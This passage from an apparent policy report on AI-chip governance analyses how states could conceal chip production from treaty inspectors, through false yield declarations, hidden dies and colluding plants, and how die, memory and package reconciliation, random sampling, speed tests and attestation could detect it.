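Work in progress here means dies on finished wafers that are still waiting for testing or cutting. Suppose a fab completes 10,000 wafers a month, each with 63 candidate dies, and work in progress stays constant. The true yield is 60%, but the operator declares 55%.

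| Dies per month | True | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| Good dies | 378,000 | 346,500 |
| Scrap | 252,000 | 283,500 |

Both accounts balance, but the declared one omits 31,500 good dies a month. That is 378,000 dies a year, equal to one month's true output. At a packaging yield of 95%, they would be enough for about 359,000 H100-type accelerators, if the state could also hide the memory and packaging they need.

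To get the same number of dies from undeclared wafers, the fab would have to hide about 830 wafers a month. That would require 830 extra blanks and, at 18 exposures per wafer, about 15,000 extra exposures. Declaring a false yield requires no extra blanks or exposures, so even a perfect wafer count would not reveal it.

The false figure would also look plausible. In the Poisson model, a 60% yield for an 814 mm² die corresponds to 0.063 defects per cm², and a 55% yield to 0.073. Both yields fall within the 50–85% range that Epoch AI considers typical for advanced logic.

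Chip designers worry about the same kind of deception when they hire a contract manufacturer. The University of Florida's lecture slides *Hardware Metering* (2018) note that the manufacturer decides or predicts the yield. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) lists "overbuilding", the production of more chips than the designer ordered, among the recognised threats to chip security. One proposed defence is to lock every chip until the designer issues a key for it. But a manufacturer could understate its yield, request extra keys to replace the chips that supposedly failed, and use those keys to unlock hidden chips.

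Some later schemes therefore encode the test results so that only the designer can tell which chips passed. This encoding would help if the designer and the fab had different interests or were in countries that distrusted each other, but it would do little to reassure foreign inspectors about Huawei and SMIC, because China could instruct both companies to submit the same false figures.

The other entries in the account can also be false, but they are easier to check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the methodology behind many of the wafer estimates above, allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting, so at 10,000 wafers a month, roughly 2,300 to 9,200 wafers would be at this stage. Overstating that stock by 500 wafers would hide about 18,900 good dies once. To hide as many again the next month, the operator would have to claim another 500 nonexistent wafers, and inspectors could check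 the claim by counting the carriers.

An operator might also claim to have scrapped whole wafers that it actually finished, hiding about 38 good dies per wafer. The agreement could require fabs to keep scrapped wafers, with their identity codes, until an inspector has watched them being destroyed.

### Checking the rejected dies

Inspectors could also watch the destruction of rejected dies. In the example, the operator has declared 283,500 rejects but has only 252,000. To match its declaration, it would have to find substitutes for the missing 31,500 or destroy that many good dies, which would defeat the purpose of the deception.

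Inspectors should count the dies, not just weigh the scrap. At the standard wafer thickness, an H100-sized die weighs about 1.5 grams, so the hidden dies weigh about 46 kg. The incomplete dies and other offcuts from 10,000 wafers weigh around 350 kg, so an operator could easily use some of them to replace the missing weight.

The draft by Scher and colleagues keeps broken chips on its register until inspectors certify their destruction. If the same rule applied to dies, all 630,000 candidates would count as good until the state destroyed the rejects under supervision. The state would then gain nothing by declaring a low yield, because any die that escaped destruction would still count against its allowance. The drawback is that the rule would also count rejects that manufacturers keep to study why they failed, and any they may store for a cheaper product.

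Inspectors could also check wafer test maps, which show which dies on a wafer passed and which failed. The packaging plant uses these maps to decide which dies to package. The operator in the example would have to mark about three working dies on each wafer as failures, in addition to the 25 that really failed. Nobody would notice this on a single wafer. Across thousands of wafers, the false failures might look too evenly spread, since real defects tend to cluster. But the operator could avoid this pattern by tightening the test limits so that the slowest working dies failed.

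Inspectors would learn more by comparing the map from the test with the one on the packaging line. The operator would need to know where the hidden dies are to package them, so it would have to keep a second, accurate set of maps. It could avoid this by packaging dies without testing them first. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) points out that a factory selling surplus chips illegally has no obligation to test them thoroughly. Skipping the test would be expensive for AI accelerators, because at a 60% die yield, two out of five one-die packages would contain a bad die and each waste several HBM stacks.

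Retesting a sample of the declared scrap would catch good dies that the operator had mislabelled and left in the pile. In the example, one declared reject in nine would pass, so even a few dozen dies chosen at random would probably include some good ones. If the operator had removed the good dies, the pile would contain fewer dies than declared. Inspectors should therefore count the same pile they sample.

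Inspectors can retest dies most reliably before the wafer is cut. An uncut wafer has exactly 63 positions, so the operator cannot replace a missing good die with a bad one from elsewhere. Inspectors could also match each result to the map more easily.

Some rejects would pass a second test even at an honest fab, because a die close to the speed limit can fail one test and pass the next. The parties would need to agree on how many such passes are normal and which repairs must come before the test. Many chips contain spare memory cells that the manufacturer can connect in place of faulty ones. An operator that delayed this repair could show inspectors a die that really failed, then fix it after they leave.

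These checks would have to continue outside the fab, because wafers usually leave it uncut and the rejected dies are separated at the packaging or test site. The account should therefore follow each wafer by its identity code until every die on it is packaged, stored or destroyed.

### Existing inspection proposals

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors could check a country's account of its AI chips. In Appendix G, he shows that adapted nuclear methods could do this, but states that the appendix isn't a policy recommendation. He considers three ways to produce chips secretly.

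| Way to produce chips secretly | Baker's main countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Declare the machines but under-report their output | Instruments on machines or power systems, monitoring of the fab's purchases, permanent checkpoints at its exits |
| Hide extra machines in a declared fab | Inspections, checks of the building against its plans, monitoring of purchases, checkpoints that also look for machine parts coming in |
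| Build a secret fab | Satellites and other intelligence, monitoring of suppliers' sales, inspections of suspicious sites |

The countermeasures for under-reported output would work well against hidden wafers. Instruments would count the extra exposures, purchase records would show the extra blank wafers, and guards at the exits could find undeclared boxes of chips. None of these checks would detect a false yield by itself. The hidden dies would pass the checkpoint on the declared number of wafers, and nobody could tell working dies from defective ones by looking.

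Baker also mentions the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", in which a plant operator files its data before learning what inspectors will check. A fab could submit its lot histories and test results every day in sealed form, and inspectors could later open the records from a few days chosen at random. This would prevent the operator from changing old records to fit an inspection, but not from filing false ones.

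Baker tentatively considers his whole system highly reliable. He believes some of its layers, including the instruments on machines, could detect each attempted violation with at least 90% probability. He bases this judgement on the history of nuclear inspections, not on a trial in a fab. He found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. That record may mean inspections deter cheating, but it also means inspectors have had few chances to show they would catch it. The known failures involved undeclared sites, such as those in Iraq.

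Nuclear inspectors can weigh a sample of uranium and measure its composition with their own instruments, but inspectors in a fab need the designer's test program and equipment that fits the chip to check whether a die works. They would probably have to use the fab's testers, and first confirm that nobody had altered them.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as "High" and think states could implement both in less than a year. The measures they describe include human inspectors, cameras and employee interviews. Interviews could be particularly useful for detecting false yield declarations, because many engineers at a fab work on raising the yield and would know the true figure.

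The two researchers rate tracking raw materials and parts lower, at "Medium", and expect it to take one to three years. A "High" rating means only that they know of no major technological obstacle. They have low confidence in most of the ratings, which assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They leave the details of tracking chip production to future work.

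Koopmanschap and Barten also expect tracking from the fab onwards to be technically sufficient, partly because states could halt production if the tracking failed. They do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty objections.

None of these proposals gives an error rate for a wafer count or explains how to verify a yield. A trial at a single fab could provide some of the missing evidence. One team would try to hide a known number of wafers and good dies, and another would try to find them.

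### How well outsiders can already estimate wafers

Outsiders can estimate a company's wafer output without entering its fabs if the company publishes enough financial information. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for TSMC's 3 nm process with SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI based its estimates on revenue and an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer. The last column shows the price at which the revenue would match SemiAnalysis's wafer count.

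| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI higher by | Price that would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's total for the whole year is about 8% higher. The true average price varies with the mix of customers and process versions, but SemiAnalysis's figures for the first and third quarters would require an average slightly above Epoch AI's range of $17,000 to $22,000.

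The uncertainty from the price range is also larger than the gap between the two central estimates. For the fourth quarter, the range gives 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. Epoch AI uses a price of about $19,000 when it calculates component costs, which would raise the fourth-quarter estimate to about 422,000.

Two similar estimates are some evidence that both are roughly right, but they do not verify the number of wafers. Analysts who follow the same company tend to use the same public statements and industry contacts, so they may make the same errors. More importantly, the revenue method counts only wafers that the company sold and reported. If a fab secretly made wafers for its government and left them out of its accounts, Epoch AI's estimate would stay the same. The method also needs revenue for each process, which a fab could stop publishing.

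The errors are also large compared with the quantity an AI chip agreement would control. The four biggest US designers accounted for about 10% of advanced wafers in 2025, so an error of 4–13% in the total could be as large as their entire share.

Outside estimates are still useful for finding gross errors. If TSMC had declared 200,000 wafers for its 3 nm fabs in the fourth quarter, both estimates would have suggested that the declaration left out nearly half of the wafers. Inspectors could make the revenue method more precise by checking invoices, which show the actual price and number of wafers for each customer.

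### How much each check reveals

Chipmakers have good reason to object to some of these checks. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* observes that designers almost inevitably expose sensitive information when they send a chip to outside companies to be made. Inspections would give another group access to this information, and each check would reveal something different.

| What inspectors examine | What they could learn |
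|---|---|
| Total wafers through the scanners | How busy the fab is |
| Wafers exposed with each mask set | How much each customer has ordered |
| Exposures per wafer | How many patterning steps the process needs |
| Good dies and wafers for the same design | The yield, and an estimate of the defect density |
| Wafer test maps | Where dies fail, and possibly why |

A wafer count reveals much less than a yield, which shows how well a company has mastered a process and what its chips cost to make. At Epoch AI's median price of $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, a good H100-sized die costs about $463 at a yield of 60% and $505 at 55%. A competitor could use the yield to set its own prices, and another fab could use it to judge how far behind it is.

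*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* warns that a malicious test facility could use its access to steal a chip's identity codes and cryptographic keys. Baker expects that directly inspecting chip-making machines to confirm that they build in the required features might be disruptive and raise stronger information security concerns than inspecting finished chips.

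Inspectors could reduce these risks by leaving the detailed data on site. The fab's staff could run the retests on their own machines while inspectors chose the wafers and watched. Inspectors would then report only whether the declared total was within the agreed margin. This would hide the fab's yields from rival companies, but the inspectors would still learn them, and some inspectors might come from a country with competing fabs.

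A state that refused to show any test data could instead let inspectors count its wafers and assume a high yield, such as 85%, the top of Epoch AI's typical range. The fab in the example would then use up 535,500 dies of its quota each month while making only 378,000. The state would have no incentive to declare a false yield, and it could decide whether keeping the real one secret was worth the lost production.

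## What could inspectors check at packaging, memory and test plants?

Finished accelerators are easier to count than dies. Each is a separate object worth thousands of dollars, and each has its own final test record showing the date, machine and result. Most makers of AI chips already give each device a serial number, according to *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong. The numbers issued at the test plant could be entered directly in the chip register that Scher and colleagues propose.

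A failed package can look just like a working one, so an operator could still lie about yield, but it would have much less room to do so than at a fab. Fab yields of 55% and 60% are equally believable. Packaging yields for the mature CoWoS-S process are between 95% and 99%, so inspectors would immediately question a declared yield of 90%.

Many packages go to a separate company for testing. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the US government wants to vet packaging and test companies directly under its export rules, rather than relying only on statements from chip designers and end users as it once did.

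### Reconciling dies, stacks and packages

A packaging plant receives logic dies from one supplier and HBM stacks from another, and combines them in a fixed ratio for each chip model. Inspectors can therefore calculate the number of packages started in three ways:

- from dies: (dies received − dies rejected before assembly − increase in die bank) ÷ dies per package
- from memory: (stacks received − stacks rejected before assembly − increase in stored stacks) ÷ stacks per package
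- from packages: packages shipped + failed packages + increase in unfinished and unshipped packages

The three results should agree. If they don't, at least one ledger is wrong.

This reconciliation can expose the false yield that a wafer count misses. In the earlier example, a fab made 378,000 good H100-type dies in a month but declared 346,500. Suppose it sends all 378,000 to a packaging plant that colludes by recording only 346,500. Each package needs five HBM stacks, 95% of packages pass, and stocks stay constant. A foreign supplier provides the memory and reports its deliveries accurately.

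| One month | True | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Dies received | 378,000 | 346,500 |
| HBM stacks received | 1,890,000 | 1,890,000 |
| Failed packages | 18,900 | 17,325 |
| Packages shipped | 359,100 | 329,175 |
| Packages started, calculated from dies | 378,000 | 346,500 |
| Packages started, calculated from memory | 378,000 | 378,000 |
| Packages started, calculated from packages | 378,000 | 346,500 |

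The declared die and package ledgers match, but the plant has received 157,500 more stacks than they account for. If the operator says the extra stacks are in storage, inspectors can ask to count them, and the operator would need another 157,500 in storage the next month. The operator can't blame failed packages, because 31,500 more failures would also have used up 31,500 more dies. It could claim the stacks were faulty on arrival, but it would then have rejected 8% of a product the memory maker had already tested, and inspectors could ask to see the rejects.

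The check works here because the memory supplier has no part in the scheme. If one government controlled the logic fab, the memory plant and the packaging plant, it could remove 31,500 dies, 157,500 stacks and 29,925 finished packages from all three plants' records, and the three results would still agree. Huawei's planned supply chain, with dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT, would come close to this arrangement.

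Inspectors would then need to count something else, such as interposer wafers. The hidden packages would use about 1,125 of these a month, at 28 packages per wafer. At the memory plant, each stack needs one base die, so the number of base dies limits the number of stacks. Counting base dies is a good check if another company makes them. Counting memory dies is less useful, since the memory maker can understate its yield just as the operator of a logic fab can.

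Inspectors at the gate could also look for undeclared shipments. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Accelerators are far smaller than missiles, but the operator in the example would have to move about 1,000 hidden ones a day. Inspectors could open boxes and compare serial numbers with the shipping list.

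Unfinished work is the hardest entry to check. A package spends about eight weeks in assembly and testing, so a plant that starts 378,000 a month has nearly 700,000 in progress. Overstating that number by 4.5% would conceal a one-time total of 31,500 packages. Inspectors would have to count the unfinished packages at the start and end of the period, ideally without warning.

Operators could also claim that missing items had just left for another site. Baker suggests that data centres and warehouses might have to hold chips for a minimum time between receiving and shipping them, so inspectors can find them. The same rule would suit a test plant. Failed packages should stay on site until inspectors have watched them being destroyed, because some of the dies and stacks inside may still work.

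### How many items do inspectors need to check?

Inspectors could not examine 329,175 packages a month one by one, but a random sample can reveal widespread falsification. If a share *f* of the items on a list is false, and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false item is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the items are false, each check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 299 checks all miss is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one false item.

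| Share of items that are false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks barely depends on the length of the list, as long as the list is much longer than the sample. For short lists the formula asks for slightly too many checks, because it ignores the fact that inspectors won't pick the same item twice. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the exact version, for *m* checks on a list of *N* items of which *k* are false:

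P = 1 − C(N − k, m) ÷ C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a list of 1,000 packages with ten false ones, 258 checks are enough.

A clean sample doesn't prove that the whole list is correct. If 1% of the month's declared packages were false, or nearly 3,300 accelerators, the 299 checks would still find none of them about 5% of the time. Random sampling is particularly likely to miss small violations. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* calculates that an audit with a 10% chance of selecting each item would find at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but would find a single bad item only 10% of the time. Inspectors would have to check about 56,000 packages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 16 false H100s in the month's output.

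For the calculation to hold, the operator must also submit the list before inspectors select items from it. The operator must be unable to predict or influence the selection, or to replace a selected item before inspectors check it. Any item the operator cannot produce must count as false.

Finally, the formula assumes that inspectors recognise every false item they check. If they recognise only half of the false items, they need 598 checks instead of 299. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) allows for a similar problem in a scheme for detecting banned training runs. Inspectors would look for stored copies of a model on randomly chosen chips, but a chip that took part in the run might not have stored one.

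### Items and plants that are not on the list

Under a production cap, a state has more reason to leave accelerators out of its declaration than to declare ones that don't exist. Checking declared items would reveal dummies and mislabelled models, but not omitted chips. Inspectors therefore also need to pick packages from the factory floor, storerooms and outgoing boxes, and look up their serial numbers in the declaration. The same formula applies, with *f* as the share of packages on site that are missing from the declaration.

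Neither kind of sampling can detect an undeclared plant, however large the sample, because all the sampled items come from declared sites.

Nuclear inspections have had this weakness. Baker identifies four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency found none of these facilities mainly through its ordinary procedures. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using special powers that the UN Security Council granted after the Gulf War.

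The ledgers of other plants offer some protection, because a secret packaging line needs dies and memory. If inspectors can account for every die and memory stack from the declared plants, a secret line would need secret suppliers too. But a fab that had hidden 31,500 dies a month could supply such a line, if the state also had undeclared memory. The line could be far smaller than a secret logic fab. It would need capacity for only the 1,125 interposer wafers mentioned above, less than 2% of what analysts estimate TSMC had at the end of 2025.

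Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. That search would have to cover not only finished chips but also stored dies and HBM, which a secret packaging line could use.

### Testing the declared FLOP/s

A correct count of packages gives a correct total in FLOP/s only if each model performs as declared. To check this, inspectors could time a sampled chip on a calculation with a known number of operations. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows each takes about 2*n*³ operations. With 16,384 rows, that is 8.8 trillion operations, which an H100 at its rated 989 TFLOP/s would finish in 8.9 milliseconds.

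Real chips usually take longer because they also have to move data and stay within their power limit. The parties would therefore need to agree on the program, number format, power setting and cooling. They could then compare each result with those from reference chips of the same model.

If a chip runs faster than its declared peak in the test, the declaration is false, but a result at or below that peak doesn't confirm the declaration, because the chip may be set to run below its full capability. Inspectors should try to raise the clock speed and power limit, load other versions of the control software, and read the fuses that record which processor blocks are permanently off. They should also ask the designer which settings the factory can change. Even then, they could not rule out an undocumented way to unlock more performance, so the designer should have to prove that any reduction is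 permanent.

Inspectors can check a chip model's rating by testing a few chips, but they need a larger sample to find mislabelled units. Suppose a plant declares 100,000 of the cheaper, 114-block H100s, but 5% of them are actually the top version. Testing 59 chips chosen at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one mislabelled chip. The false labels would hide about 1,200 H100-equivalents, based on the ratings given earlier.

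One precedent is the independent testing that the United States requires before H200-class chips go to China. The laboratory must cover every shipment, but it may test a representative sample of each batch. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the laboratory checks the chip's total processing performance, its memory capacity and bandwidth, and the speed of its connections to other chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. A treaty would need a laboratory that all the parties trusted, or a joint one.

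The US test also needs less precision than a treaty test would. It only has to show that a chip's TPP is below 21,000. The H200, which has the same peak rate as the H100, is at about 15,830, so a measurement error of a few per cent would not change the result. If a treaty added up the ratings of a million H100s, an error of 1% would change the total by 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### What a physical examination shows

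Inspectors could also look inside a few packages. They can use X-rays to count the dies and memory stacks without destroying the package. After removing the lid, they can measure the dies with a microscope. They may have to cut through a memory stack to count its layers, because manufacturers can fit more layers into the same height by grinding the dies thinner.

| Declared feature | What an examination can establish | What it leaves open |
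|---|---|---|
| Logic area | Length and width of each visible die | Layers hidden beneath the top one |
| Number of dies | How many pieces of silicon are in the package | Which of them do the calculating |
| HBM stacks | How many there are, and their layers if cut open | Whether each stack works and is switched on |

A physical examination shows how well a chip could perform if unlocked, so inspectors also need a speed test to measure its current performance and tell apart chips that use the same silicon. The dies of an H100 and an H20 would measure the same, but a genuine H20 would perform far below an H100 in a speed test. If a chip labelled as an H20 didn't, inspectors would know that somebody had mislabelled or unlocked it.

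Cutting chips open is practical only for small samples. If inspectors destroyed 20 packages a month to check the declared design, a different design would have to make up at least about 14% of the output for them to have a 95% chance of finding it. They would have to check larger samples with X-rays and speed tests, which leave the chips usable.

### Borrowing from export controls

Export officials face a related problem in finding out whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year, and suggests that they could also help monitor international AI agreements. The checks apply to chips after sale, so only some would work at a factory.

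| Method | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald | Use at a production site |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a random sample of chips through shipping and sales documents | Low | Yes, back to the die and memory suppliers as well as forward to the buyer |
| Visit the site and check serial numbers against inventory records | High | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Inspect by live video, through fixed cameras or a guided tour | Medium | Partly, between visits |
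| Ask the owner to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice | High | Yes, for chips in storage or recently shipped |
| Estimate a chip's location from its response time to known servers | High | No |
| Check customers and how they use the chips | Low to medium | No |

The ratings are based on judgement, not trials. A document check gets a low rating because companies can forge paperwork. It would be somewhat stronger at a factory, because the reconciliation compares papers from companies that may have no reason to help each other cheat.

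The response-time method relies on the limit to how fast signals can travel. A chip that answers a server within a few milliseconds must be fairly close to it. But a chip can answer only once it is installed and connected to a network, so the method cannot locate chips that are still in a factory, a warehouse or a lorry.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that owners who receive a return request send the chosen chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. An agreement could set the same deadline for bringing chips from a test plant's storeroom to an inspection laboratory, since the operator would not have to remove them from a working server.

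Serial numbers alone are weak evidence because they can be copied. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that was already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking staff identities, looking for signs of tampering on labels, and testing whether the equipment works.

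Inspectors could use serial numbers for a quick first check and cryptographic attestation to confirm the result. Attestation uses a secret key stored inside the chip. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signature that only its key could produce. Attestation takes longer than reading a label in a data centre, but a test plant has to power up every chip anyway. Inspectors could record an attestation for each unit during the final test and repeat the check months later, when the chip is in a server.

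Attestation shows that a chip is the one named in a declaration, so a copied sticker would fail this check. An undeclared chip could still pass, because the manufacturer gives each chip its key and could give valid keys to chips that it leaves off the list. To find out whether the declaration includes every chip, inspectors would need to examine the ledgers and carry out checks on the factory floor.

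### Comparing the count with the accounts

Financial records offer a separate estimate of how many chips a company has made. Companies record unsold stock at its manufacturing cost, so

number of chips = value of stock ÷ cost per chip

Epoch AI used this method for the H20s that Nvidia could not sell after the US restricted exports in April 2025. Nvidia reported a $1.9 billion write-down, a reduction in the recorded value of its inventory. Epoch AI divided that by its estimate of the cost of making an H20, which adds up the costs of the logic die, memory, packaging and other parts. The result was 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as in independent reports.

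The result depends heavily on the cost per chip. Epoch AI's range corresponds to between about $2,700 and $3,200 for each H20.

| Assumed cost of an H20 | Chips in a $1.9 billion write-down |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 950,000 |
| $2,700 | 700,000 |
| $3,200 | 590,000 |
| $3,480 (Epoch AI's estimate for an H200) | 550,000 |
| $4,000 | 475,000 |

Epoch AI treats the match with the independent reports as support for its cost estimates. Inspectors would want to do the reverse and check a declared number of chips, which would require already knowing the cost. The match is encouraging for both uses if the reports came from people who knew the shipment figures. It would mean much less if the reports' figures were also calculated by dividing Nvidia's loss by a similar cost.

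A write-down may also differ from the full cost of the chips. If a company expected to recover half that cost, the same write-down would represent twice as many chips as if it expected to recover nothing. Companies can later reverse a write-down. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X chips in 2025, then reversed $360 million of that when it received export licences and sold some of the chips. An analyst who used only the remaining $440 million would miss 45% of the original batch.

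Inspectors with access to the company's books could avoid most of these problems, because they would see each model's recorded cost and whether the company had written it down to zero. Even the published inventory total can expose a large exaggeration. Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026. At Epoch AI's cost figure of $3,480 per chip, the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock would account for about $2.4 billion of that. A claim of 3 million unsold H200s would require more than $10 billion of finished goods, which is more than Nvidia reported for all its products.
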